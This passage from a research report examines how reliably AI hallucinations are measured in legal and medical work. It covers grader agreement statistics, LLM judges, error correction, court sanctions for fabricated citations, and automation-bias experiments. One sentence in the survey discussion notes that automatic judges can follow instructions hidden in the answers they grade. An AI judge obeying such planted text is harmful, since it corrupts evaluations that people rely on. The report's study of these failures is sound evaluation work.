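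When graders give scores on a scale, researchers often report a rank correlation, which measures whether two graders put the answers in the same order. It is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when there is no relation. A grader that always scores one point below the expert has a rank correlation of 1 with the expert, although the two never give the same score. The correlation also depends on how widely the scores are spread.

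| | Expert's scores | Judge's scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide spread | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 0.90 |
| Narrow spread | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 4, 5, 5 | 0.17 |

In both rows, the judge and the expert differ by one point on two of the five answers.

### Human experts

Experts often disagree on the labels that researchers usually treat as the truth. In Chung and colleagues' study of hospital records, clinicians seldom agreed on which claims lacked support. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, the highest and lowest marks that blind reviewers gave the same answer differed by 23.9 raw points on average. Earlier research on German legal marking found a comparable range of several grade points. Pooling the reviewers' marks helps, and the pooled marks in *BenGER* had a reliability of 0.84 out of 1. Clear written instructions probably help too, since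 Magesh and colleagues' graders, who had such instructions, reached a kappa of 0.77.

Graders sometimes disagree because the marking rules have gaps. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. The rules settled how to mark ten of the answers, and all 29 graders gave those similar scores. On the other five, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two. Twenty-two models scored in or near the range of the two examiners who agreed, and only one came close to the third examiner's range.

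The examiners' agreement score was 0.36, where 1 is perfect, while a panel of three leading models scored 0.77. The models mostly took the same side of a disputed rule, so their higher score does not mean that they marked better. A researcher who chooses a judge by its agreement with a human panel will tend to choose one that repeats the majority's view.

In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians judged whether answers to 150 questions about recovery from surgery were correct. The answers came from four versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement between the clinicians (kappa) was 0.62 for the plain model but 0.45 for the best version, which combined fine-tuning with retrieval. Prabha and colleagues suggest that the better systems wrote more nuanced answers,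 which are harder to judge.

A simpler but partial explanation is that 97.3% of the best version's answers were correct, so chance agreement was very high and a few disagreements were enough to lower kappa. This does not explain why the fine-tuned and retrieval versions, which had nearly the same accuracy (92.7% and 91.3%), had kappas of 0.41 and 0.68. Both kappas are uncertain, however, and their confidence intervals overlap.

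### Entailment models

Entailment models need little computing power and give the same score every time, but they can process only a short text at once. The one that Tamo and colleagues used for bar exam answers takes 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words, which was enough for a short passage stating a rule. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tests legal RAG systems in Canada with court decisions that average 7,550 words, so a program would have to cut each decision into at least 20 pieces to fit that limit.

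Splitting a decision into pieces not only separates passages that belong together but also gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly finds support in 1% of irrelevant pieces, and the program accepts a claim when any piece seems to support it, an unsupported claim checked against 20 pieces has about an 18% chance of passing (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Even when a text fits in the classifier's input, the relevant sentence may be one of many. The classifier gives one set of probabilities for the whole text, and developers have trained most of these models on short pairs, often a single sentence and a statement. The surrounding sentences can weaken the effect of the relevant one and push the verdict towards neutral.

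These models are also weak when a claim takes several steps to reach. Suppose the statute gives a landlord 30 days from the end of the tenancy to pay, and the record shows that the tenancy ended on 1 March. Neither text alone implies that the landlord must pay by 31 March, so the reader has to combine them and count the days. Diagnostic arguments also take several steps, which may be why Tamo and colleagues' classifier scored a sensible argument for NSTEMI slightly below zero.

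Another problem in law is a shortage of training data. ContractNLI supplies labelled examples, but only from non-disclosure agreements, and Tamo and colleagues had to use a classifier trained on general English. Such a classifier has been trained on few examples in which the label depends on the difference between "may" and "shall", or between a majority opinion and a dissent.

Researchers can measure these errors on pairs that people have labelled, or rescore the same answers with another classifier, as Tamo and colleagues did for the cardiac cases. But a second classifier cannot reveal errors that both make. Abbas and colleagues found that entailment models did not reliably detect that a number in the source had changed, which suggests that many of these models share some errors.

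### LLM judges in medicine

An LLM judge can read a whole record or court decision and follow an argument with several steps. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used such judges on medical text. The table shows how closely the judges matched human experts in the studies whose results the review compared.

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
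|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The tasks range from checking facts in hospital summaries to rating empathy, so the medians are weak evidence of how well graders judge whether claims are supported. The result can also depend on whether a judge has to match one expert or most of them. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority on only 51%. Graders have more trouble with deliberately altered material. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it validated ordinary medical concepts, but 0.24 when it validated concepts that researchers had altered.

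Li and colleagues also warn that a judge may share blind spots with the model it grades if both come from the same family. Prabha and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers for faithfulness and hallucination, then compared those scores with one clinician's. They defined faithfulness as agreement with a reference answer, which is closer to what this report calls correctness. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the clinician's scores, which run from 1 to 5.

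| System | Faithfulness correlation | Spread | Hallucination correlation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.901 | 1.64 | 0.901 | 1.57 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.882 | 1.10 | 0.725 | 0.77 |
| Retrieval | 0.821 | 0.94 | 0.802 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 0.734 | 0.69 | 0.813 | 0.52 |

The correlation for faithfulness fell from 0.90 for the plain model to 0.73 for the best system. Prabha and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that automatic grading is less reliable for more complex systems. But the spread of scores also narrowed from the plain model to the best system, because nearly all of the best system's answers scored close to 5.

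The published figures allow a rough test of this explanation. Treating the rank correlations as ordinary ones gives a typical gap between the judge's and clinician's scores of about 0.75 points for the plain model and 0.58 for the best system. The scores were therefore closer for the best system, even though their correlation was lower. The narrower range probably explains most of the fall in the correlation for faithfulness. It explains the hallucination results less well, since the best system had the narrowest spread but not the lowest correlation.

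A small average gap between the judge's scores and the clinician's is weak evidence that the judge can be trusted. When almost every answer deserves a 5, a judge that always gives a 5 will also come close to the clinician, but it will miss the few bad answers, which are the ones that matter for safety.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three judges, including GPT-5 Mini, could tell when answers to patients' questions left out something important. The judges rated a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one between 49% and 66% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Using these ratings to catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

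The LLM judges often reached the same verdict as the clinician for a different reason. When both judge and clinician called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in 24.6% of cases and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one case about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's reason was that the answer lacked advice on when to stop exercising and seek care. GPT-5 Mini sorted these reasons into categories, so the percentages also depend on an LLM judge.

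Graders can also be too strict. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on clinical notes, warns that a grader will flag sound medical inferences and inflate the error rate if it is told to treat every statement without a direct source as a hallucination.

### LLM judges in law

*BenGER* tested whether each of six LLM judges could replace a randomly chosen reviewer in marking answers to German legal problems. Two judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7, passed this test on human answers. In a separate comparison with a single expert's marks, GPT-5.4-mini passed on human answers but failed completely on answers written by language models. For marks on whether the result was right, the correlation fell from 0.76 on human answers to 0.62 on models' answers. This is a problem for studies of hallucination, which grade only models' answers.

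*SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal writing, lists other known faults. Automatic judges can change their marks from one run to the next, favour long answers, and follow instructions hidden in the answer they are grading. The survey finds that writing a marking scheme for the particular task is the most effective way to bring automatic and human marks closer together. Adding detail to the scheme may not be enough, though. In DeLucia and colleagues' medical test, finer marking schemes made the judges flag more answers but did not help them tell complete answers from incomplete ones.

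### Traps in New York court decisions

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a court decision supports a claim. Its test, PARCEL, uses claims that imitate the short explanations American lawyers put in brackets after a citation. A model wrote 849 claims supported by 85 recent decisions of the New York Court of Appeals. A model then altered these claims to produce versions that the decisions contradicted or did not mention. Of the 3,396 claims in the final set, half are contradicted by the decision, a quarter are supported and a quarter are not mentioned.

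Seven language models received the full text of a decision and one claim at a time. Their accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. On average, they wrongly accepted 4.3% of claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of claims that were absent from it. Llama accepted nearly half of the absent claims. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each kind of trap.

| Trap | What the false claim does | Average | Lowest | Highest |
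|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed scope | Alters a condition, such as "if" to "regardless of" | 97 | 93 | 100 |
| Reversed logic | Reverses the outcome | 96 | 91 | 99 |
| Swapped name | Substitutes another person or statute from the decision | 91 | 80 | 98 |
| Swapped authority | Credits the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse | 86 | 77 | 98 |
| Missing detail | Adds a plausible fact, such as a filing date | 81 | 45 | 97 |
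| Unaddressed argument | Describes the court declining to address an argument that never came up | 80 | 66 | 93 |
| Phantom citation | Adds a relevant precedent that the decision never mentions | 72 | 24 | 95 |

A model can catch a reversed outcome by finding one sentence that conflicts with the claim, whereas rejecting a phantom citation requires establishing that the decision never mentions the precedent. Swapped authority was the hardest contradiction to catch, probably because the misattributed sentence does appear in the decision and the model has to identify whose opinion it belongs to.

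Some of the errors are debatable. One claim describes an appeal over leaving the scene of an accident that injured someone, but the decision gives only the number of the statute that makes this a crime. Demir and Canbaz labelled the claim as absent, but most of the models called it supported. A lawyer who knows the statute might agree with the models. Romanov and Shivade similarly let clinicians use their medical knowledge when labelling hospital notes.

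The winning model may also have had an advantage, because Gemini 3 Flash extracted the lawyers' explanations that the researchers based the claims on. The models mostly failed on different claims. At least three of the seven were wrong on 290 claims, but all seven were wrong on only eight, so a vote among several models could catch many of the errors.

### Valid cases missing from the answer key

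A grader can also be wrong because its answer key is incomplete. The 532 questions in *CanLegalRAGBench* imitate questions that lawyers and members of the public might ask about Canadian law. Law students and a paralegal wrote the reference answers and listed relevant cases, about six per question. Automatic scoring treats any unlisted case as irrelevant, even though several lines of cases can support the same legal point.

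Zhao and colleagues therefore asked legal experts to read the cases that four search systems had found for 30 of the questions. The experts judged many of the supposedly irrelevant cases relevant, and the researchers added them to the key. All four systems then scored substantially higher on a measure that gives more credit for relevant cases near the top of the results.

Recall, the share of relevant cases that a system finds, fell for most of the four systems when the experts added missing cases to the answer key. Recall can fall even if a system found some of the added cases, because it may have missed others. Suppose the key lists four cases, and a system finds two of them plus three relevant cases that are not listed. Its recall is 50%. If the experts add those three and five more that other systems found, its recall drops to 42% (5 of 12). The ranking of the systems hardly changed,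 so the incomplete key was more reliable for comparing the systems than for measuring how well each one performed.

Written answers show a similar pattern. When models answered from the listed cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, found 58–63% of their claims in the reference answers. When they answered from the results of their own searches, the figure fell to 42–49%. The share of claims supported by the passages they answered from fell much less, from 75–80% to 71–77%. Some searches must have missed useful cases, but many of the claims that did not match the reference answers still had support.

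Zhao and colleagues checked two samples of 25 claims that the judge had marked as unsupported and found that about 40% of these verdicts were wrong in one sample and about 60% in the other. Most of the wrongly flagged claims were introductory remarks or sentences that combined several passages. Correcting only for these false flags would cut the unsupported rate from 20% to about 12% in the first case and from 23% to about 9% in the second, which would reverse their order. With samples this small, the reversal could easily be due to chance.

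### How grader error distorts a low rate

A grader's false flags matter most when few claims are unsupported. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claims are unsupported, and the grader flags 90% of those (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the supported ones (its specificity). It would flag 180 unsupported claims and 490 supported ones, so about 73% of its flags would be false.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
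| Unsupported | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Supported | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | **670** | **9,330** | **10,000** |

The grader flags 6.7% of claims, more than three times the true rate of unsupported claims, and 73% of its flags are false (490 of 670). If half the claims were unsupported, the same grader would flag 47.5%, close to the true 50%. False flags therefore distort high rates like those in *HalluHard* much less.

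The seven models in PARCEL were better graders than this on average. They caught about 92% of the contradicted and absent claims and passed 97.8% of the supported ones. But three quarters of PARCEL's claims are false. If only 2% of claims were unsupported, a grader with the same error rates would flag 4.0% of claims, and more than half of those it flagged would be supported.

A low reported rate limits how many false flags a grader can have raised. Das and colleagues' lowest claim-level rate was 1.5%, so their grader cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 1.5% of that system's supported claims. Most of the claims it did flag could still have been supported.

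### Correcting the rate

If researchers know the grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards to the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

- Corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

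In the example, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.017 ÷ 0.85, which gives the true rate of 2%.

Researchers have to estimate both figures by having people label a sample of claims that the grader has also checked. At low rates, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. The corrected rate would be 0.8% if the real specificity were 94%, and 3.1% if it were 96%. Lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% would raise the corrected rate only from 2.0% to 2.3%.

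A sample of 200 supported claims estimates specificity to within about three percentage points, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 5%. Narrowing that margin to one point would take about 1,800 supported claims. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled examples per condition and concludes that this is too few for a precise corrected figure.

It is often more efficient to sample flagged and passed claims separately. Suppose experts read 100 of the 670 flagged claims and find that 27 are really unsupported. They also read 500 of the 9,330 passed claims and find one more. The estimate is then:

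- 27% × 6.7% + 0.2% × 93.3% = 2.0%

Most of the reading goes into claims the judge passed, which are numerous but rarely wrong. Finding one error in a sample of 500 passed claims is compatible with a true error rate of about 1.1%, which would raise the total share of unsupported claims to 2.8%. Zhao and colleagues checked only flagged claims, so they could measure how many flags were false but not how many unsupported claims the judge missed.

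A correction for one model may not work for another. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers can reuse a judge's measured sensitivity and specificity only if these stay the same from one model to the next. Otherwise they need new labels for each model. Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 2%, but one writes more introductory remarks of the kind that Gemini wrongly flagged. If the judge's specificity is 95% for that system and 97% for the other, the measured rates will be 6.7% and 4.7%, and the second system will look better even though the true rates are equal.

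Human labels contain errors too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that these carry over into the judge's measured error rates. The effect can be large when failures are rare. Suppose experts catch all 200 unsupported claims in the example but also mislabel 2% of the supported ones, or 196 claims. A perfect judge would flag only 200 of the 396 claims the experts labeled unsupported, so its measured sensitivity would be about 50%.

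## What happens when unsupported answers reach courts and clinics

Courts offer the best public record of what happens when people rely on unsupported answers, because opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations and judges publish what they find. Medicine has no comparable record, so much of the evidence about clinics comes from experiments.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to late 2026

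The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that do not exist. When the court and the airline challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for the original error and partly for standing by it. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

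Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025. It has grown quickly.

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The first two figures come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the last comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

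Charlotin normally includes a decision only if it finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material, usually invented citations. Some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed are also included. The total covers dozens of countries and includes warnings as well as punishments.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the October version of the database and found that most of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves (885) rather than lawyers (587). The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

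*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) shows a similar split in Britain. When it reached 100 entries in October 2026, 64% concerned people representing themselves and 18% concerned lawyers. Matthew Lee, the barrister who keeps the tracker, includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, along with related false citations, and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI.

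The number of new cases may be falling. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered.

The fall is probably due in part to delays in adding cases to the database. It grew by 1,644 entries between mid-December 2025 and 23 November 2026, but the four quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. So about 250 of the new entries must concern older cases, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too as Charlotin finds more decisions.

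### A Florida appeal

The errors have also changed since *Mata*. *Capital Standard, LLC v. U.S. Bank National Association* (Rothstein-Youakim, 2026), a Florida appeal court's judgment of 21 August, describes a lawyer whose two briefs contained 46 hallucinations. At least 31 of them, all those in the first brief, cited or quoted real cases for statements that are not in them.

The appellants' lawyer repeatedly cited a two-page decision as authority on when a party ratifies a transaction, but the decision was about whether a complaint was adequate and never uses the word "ratification". Another decision, cited as authority on people who buy property in good faith, was about whether a houseboat qualified for a homestead exemption. After the bank's lawyers pointed out two of the misused cases in their reply, the appellants' lawyer filed a second brief with fifteen more hallucinations, including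 an invented case.

In January 2026 the court listed all 46 and gave the lawyer four days to file every cited case, with the supporting passage highlighted. He did not respond for more than a month. He later said that he had used AI as a "supplemental research tool" and had not fully appreciated that it could produce false citations. The judges concluded that it had been his main or only tool, because most of the legal argument relied on hallucinated authority.

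### A Crown prosecutor's imaginary case

In England, a senior prosecutor cited a non-existent case when deciding in April 2026 to continue prosecuting a child. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes the High Court judgment and the *Guardian*'s report of 3 November. The boy was 11 at the time of the alleged offence and is now 14. His lawyers had asked the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to reconsider charging him. The written record of the prosecutor's decision referred to the non-existent case, *R v J*, three times.

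The boy's lawyers discovered this after the CPS disclosed the record in October. The prosecutor replied that she had meant a real House of Lords decision, *R v JTB*. His lawyers argued that that case did not contain the legal propositions she had drawn from it either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome and dismissed the challenge.

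The judgment does not mention AI. The *Guardian* understood that the case came from an AI summary in internet search results, while the CPS said only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. If the *Guardian* is right, the prosecutor may not have chosen to use a language model.

### Who bears the cost

Lawyers pay most of the formal penalties, but their clients can lose more. The table gives the consequences in five American cases from 2026.

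| Case | Consequence for the lawyer | Consequence for the client |
|---|---|---|
| *Capital Standard* (Florida) | $1,500 fine, opponent's fees for one brief, referral to the state bar | Lost the appeal, after filing corrected briefs |
| *Prososki v. Regan* (Nebraska) | Referral for discipline | Appeal dismissed |
| Alabama Supreme Court appeal | Sanctioned | Appeal dismissed |
| Insurance dispute (Massachusetts) | Barred from the case, up to $10,000 of opponent's costs | Lost that lawyer |
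| *State v. Smith* (Nebraska) | Referral for discipline | Some arguments struck from the brief |

In the Nebraska Supreme Court's *Prososki v. Regan*, a man was appealing the terms of his divorce. His lawyer asked to replace the faulty brief, but the court struck the brief and dismissed the appeal. The Alabama court also dismissed an appeal over what it called "grossly deficient" briefs (Berg, 2026, *Alabama Justices Toss Case Over Atty's AI-Hallucinated Briefs*). The Florida judges took more care to protect the clients. They sent their order to the clients' last known addresses, allowed new briefs, and decided the appeal on those. The clients still lost, so the hallucinations probably delayed the appeal more than they affected its outcome. The Massachusetts order described in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* shows that clients can also lose their lawyer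 in the middle of a dispute.

Opponents have to look up every false citation before they can answer it. The Florida court made the lawyer pay for the brief in which the bank answered the false citations. Opponents are less likely to recover their costs from someone with no lawyer and little money. Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* reports that British property lawyers face a surge of long and often meritless AI-written claims, in which hallucinated law obscures the valid grievances.

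Courts lose time too. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, contrasted three pages from a lawyer with "a rambling 60 pages from a commercial AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). American judges say fines are partly meant to repay the court for its work, but a $1,500 fine would cover little of the time that judges and staff spent on 46 false citations.

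### Why the counts are not error rates

The databases cannot give an error rate, because they record only some of the errors and do not count the filings in which errors could have occurred. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, a ratio of one in 42,000. But nobody knows how many of those 40 million involved AI, or how many hallucinations went unnoticed. If lawyers or litigants used AI in 1% of the cases, and courts noticed one hallucination in ten, the rate among AI-assisted cases would be 2.4%, a thousand times Clio's ratio.

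People representing themselves make up about three fifths of the entries in both countries, but this does not show that they make more errors per filing than lawyers. They may use AI more often, or judges may mention their errors more readily.

Researchers can measure invented references more accurately when they can inspect every document. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references that do not exist. A comparable study of courts would have to check briefs that nobody had challenged, and it would still miss citations of real sources that do not support the claims made.

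Readers are most likely to overlook errors in which a real case is cited for the wrong point. The case appears in a database search, and Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a quick skim may even confirm that it concerns a related area of law. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cited Magesh and colleagues and shared their concern about such errors. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, already sees the problem often take the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. If models now invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, the number of errors caught could fall faster than the number made.

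It is also hard to prove that AI caused an error. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain where they came from. She said that no one had used generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine the citations' origin. A commercial tracker of AI failures listed the case, although its own rules exclude judgments that leave the origin open, as Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) points out. The tracker's summary of its source was accurate, but the source did not support labeling the case an AI failure.

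Other courts have only suspected that AI was involved. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, suspected that AI had generated the citations in one brief but acknowledged that the lawyer might have made them up. It will become harder to tell whether AI caused an error as misread cases replace invented ones. Few lawyers ever invented a case, but *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, observes that lawyers distorted the meaning of real cases long before AI. Even when a court is sure that AI was involved, it often does not know which tool was used. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers.

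### Documented harm to patients

Few published reports connect an injury to a language model's advice. One of the clearest, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, but not a doctor, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital with paranoia and began to see and hear things that were not there, both symptoms of bromide poisoning.

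The patient's doctors never saw his conversation with the model, so they could not establish what answer he had received. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide without a specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer may have been true in one setting and dangerous in another, much as a legal rule may apply in one state but not in another.

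Harm of this kind could be rare. Doctors usually review a model's suggestions before acting on them, and some studies looked for injuries and found none. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool that used GPT-4o to comment on their notes. It found no case in which the tool's advice had actively harmed a patient.

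Some harm to patients from unsupported answers very likely goes unrecorded. No opposing lawyer checks each claim in a patient's notes, as one might in a court filing. The notes are confidential, and they may not mention that the doctor consulted a chatbot. If a model wrongly suggests pneumonia and the doctor agrees, the record shows an ordinary misdiagnosis. Patients also get worse for many reasons, so a bad outcome isn't enough to show that the advice was bad. Omissions are even harder to trace because there is no false statement to find.

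The small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that harm is rare. Experiments give a better idea of the danger because researchers can deliberately give clinicians wrong advice and measure how they respond.

### When clinicians receive wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group saw the original recommendations, while the other saw a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

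Doctors who saw the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference across all six cases was 14 percentage points. If the whole effect came from the three cases with altered recommendations, accuracy on those fell by about 28 points, even though the doctors could ignore the advice and look things up elsewhere.

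A larger experiment used a different kind of AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model, and others with predictions from a model deliberately biased, for example, to predict heart failure in patients with a high body mass index.

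| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. The explanations were highlighted areas of the chest X-ray, which could show that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. They did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy. A citation is a different kind of explanation and may tell a clinician more than a highlighted image can, but only if the clinician opens it.

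The harm from the biased predictions was about four times the benefit from the standard ones. On these figures, a tool without explanations would stop helping on average if, in about one case in five, its advice was as bad as the biased model's. The threshold would be lower if the errors the tool caused were more serious than those it prevented.

Both experiments used written cases, and doctors might take more care with a real patient, or less at the end of a long shift. The researchers also chose how often the advice was wrong. The results show how far bad advice can mislead clinicians who receive it, but not how often that happens in a hospital.

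### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Some lawyers doubt that AI saves any time once someone has checked its work. PointOne's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Docs Surge*, a newsletter from a legal software company, argues that finding false citations requires verifying every citation, and that doing so by hand eliminates the benefit. Measured checking times partly support this. Fan and colleagues' student checkers needed about five minutes per claim, and at that rate a brief with 40 citations would take more than three hours to check.

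Checking can also fail. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had learned to question AI and had other sources available, but were still misled. Bot Mutiny quotes Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, as saying that people may gradually lose the ability to know when the machine is wrong.

A counterargument is that careful lawyers already read what they cite. The Florida judgment quotes a California court that called this "a fundamental duty of attorneys". If so, much of the checking is work the lawyer would have done anyway. If a model saves four hours on a brief with 40 citations, and each citation takes five minutes to check, the net saving is 40 minutes. But if the lawyer would have spent three of those five minutes reading each case anyway, checking adds 80 minutes, and the net saving is 2 hours and 40 minutes.

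The best evidence for this side comes from studies that compare whole tasks done with and without AI. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned law students to complete legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview model, with the legal research tool Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools improved work quality on most tasks, and the significant productivity gains ranged from 34% to 140%. Students who used Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI. Students who used o1-preview, which did not retrieve sources, produced more.

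Cardiologists in the AMIE trial made fewer significant errors with the model's help than without it. In the Nairobi clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without. That tool commented on decisions the clinicians had already recorded, so they had to form their own view first. This may be safer than showing them the model's diagnosis at the start.

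The studies on this side are more persuasive about average results, because they measured finished work, after whatever checking people chose to do. They do not show that people catch the rare serious error, though work done without a model contains serious errors too. The court cases provide little evidence for either side. Most of the lawyers seem to have done little or no checking, so their failures do not show that checking is useless or too slow.

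A check that each citation exists can miss false or unsupported statements of law, and it would have passed the corrected briefs in two cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false statements of law in place. In an Oregon case, lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the propositions that had rested on them. The court called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill, and the resulting orders led to the largest sum recorded for an American lawyer in the October database, $110,204.38.

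### Duties to verify

American courts mostly enforce duties that lawyers already had. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its legal basis, whatever tool produced it. Florida made this explicit on 15 June 2026. Under its rules, a signature now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", which covers misread cases as well as invented ones.

*ABA Formal Opinion 512* (2024), the American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI, directs managing lawyers to set clear policies for their firms. How much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task, so a summary for internal use may need less than a court filing.

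Courts also expect lawyers to admit errors quickly. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. The court wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they corrected their filing. Elrod (2026), chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, sanctioned a lawyer for a brief containing quotations and assertions that the cited cases did not support. Vaquill reports that the fine was $2,500 and would probably have been lower if the lawyer had been candid. The Fifth Circuit had considered requiring every lawyer to certify how they used AI, but decided against it.

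In England, the High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who misuse AI could face anything from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings or referral to the police. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, has since recommended that witnesses and experts declare their use of AI in preparing statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Under the proposal, ordinary witnesses would confirm that no AI tool had generated or influenced the substance of their statements. In a recent case that illustrates the concern, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother into the most "tear-jerking" statement it could.

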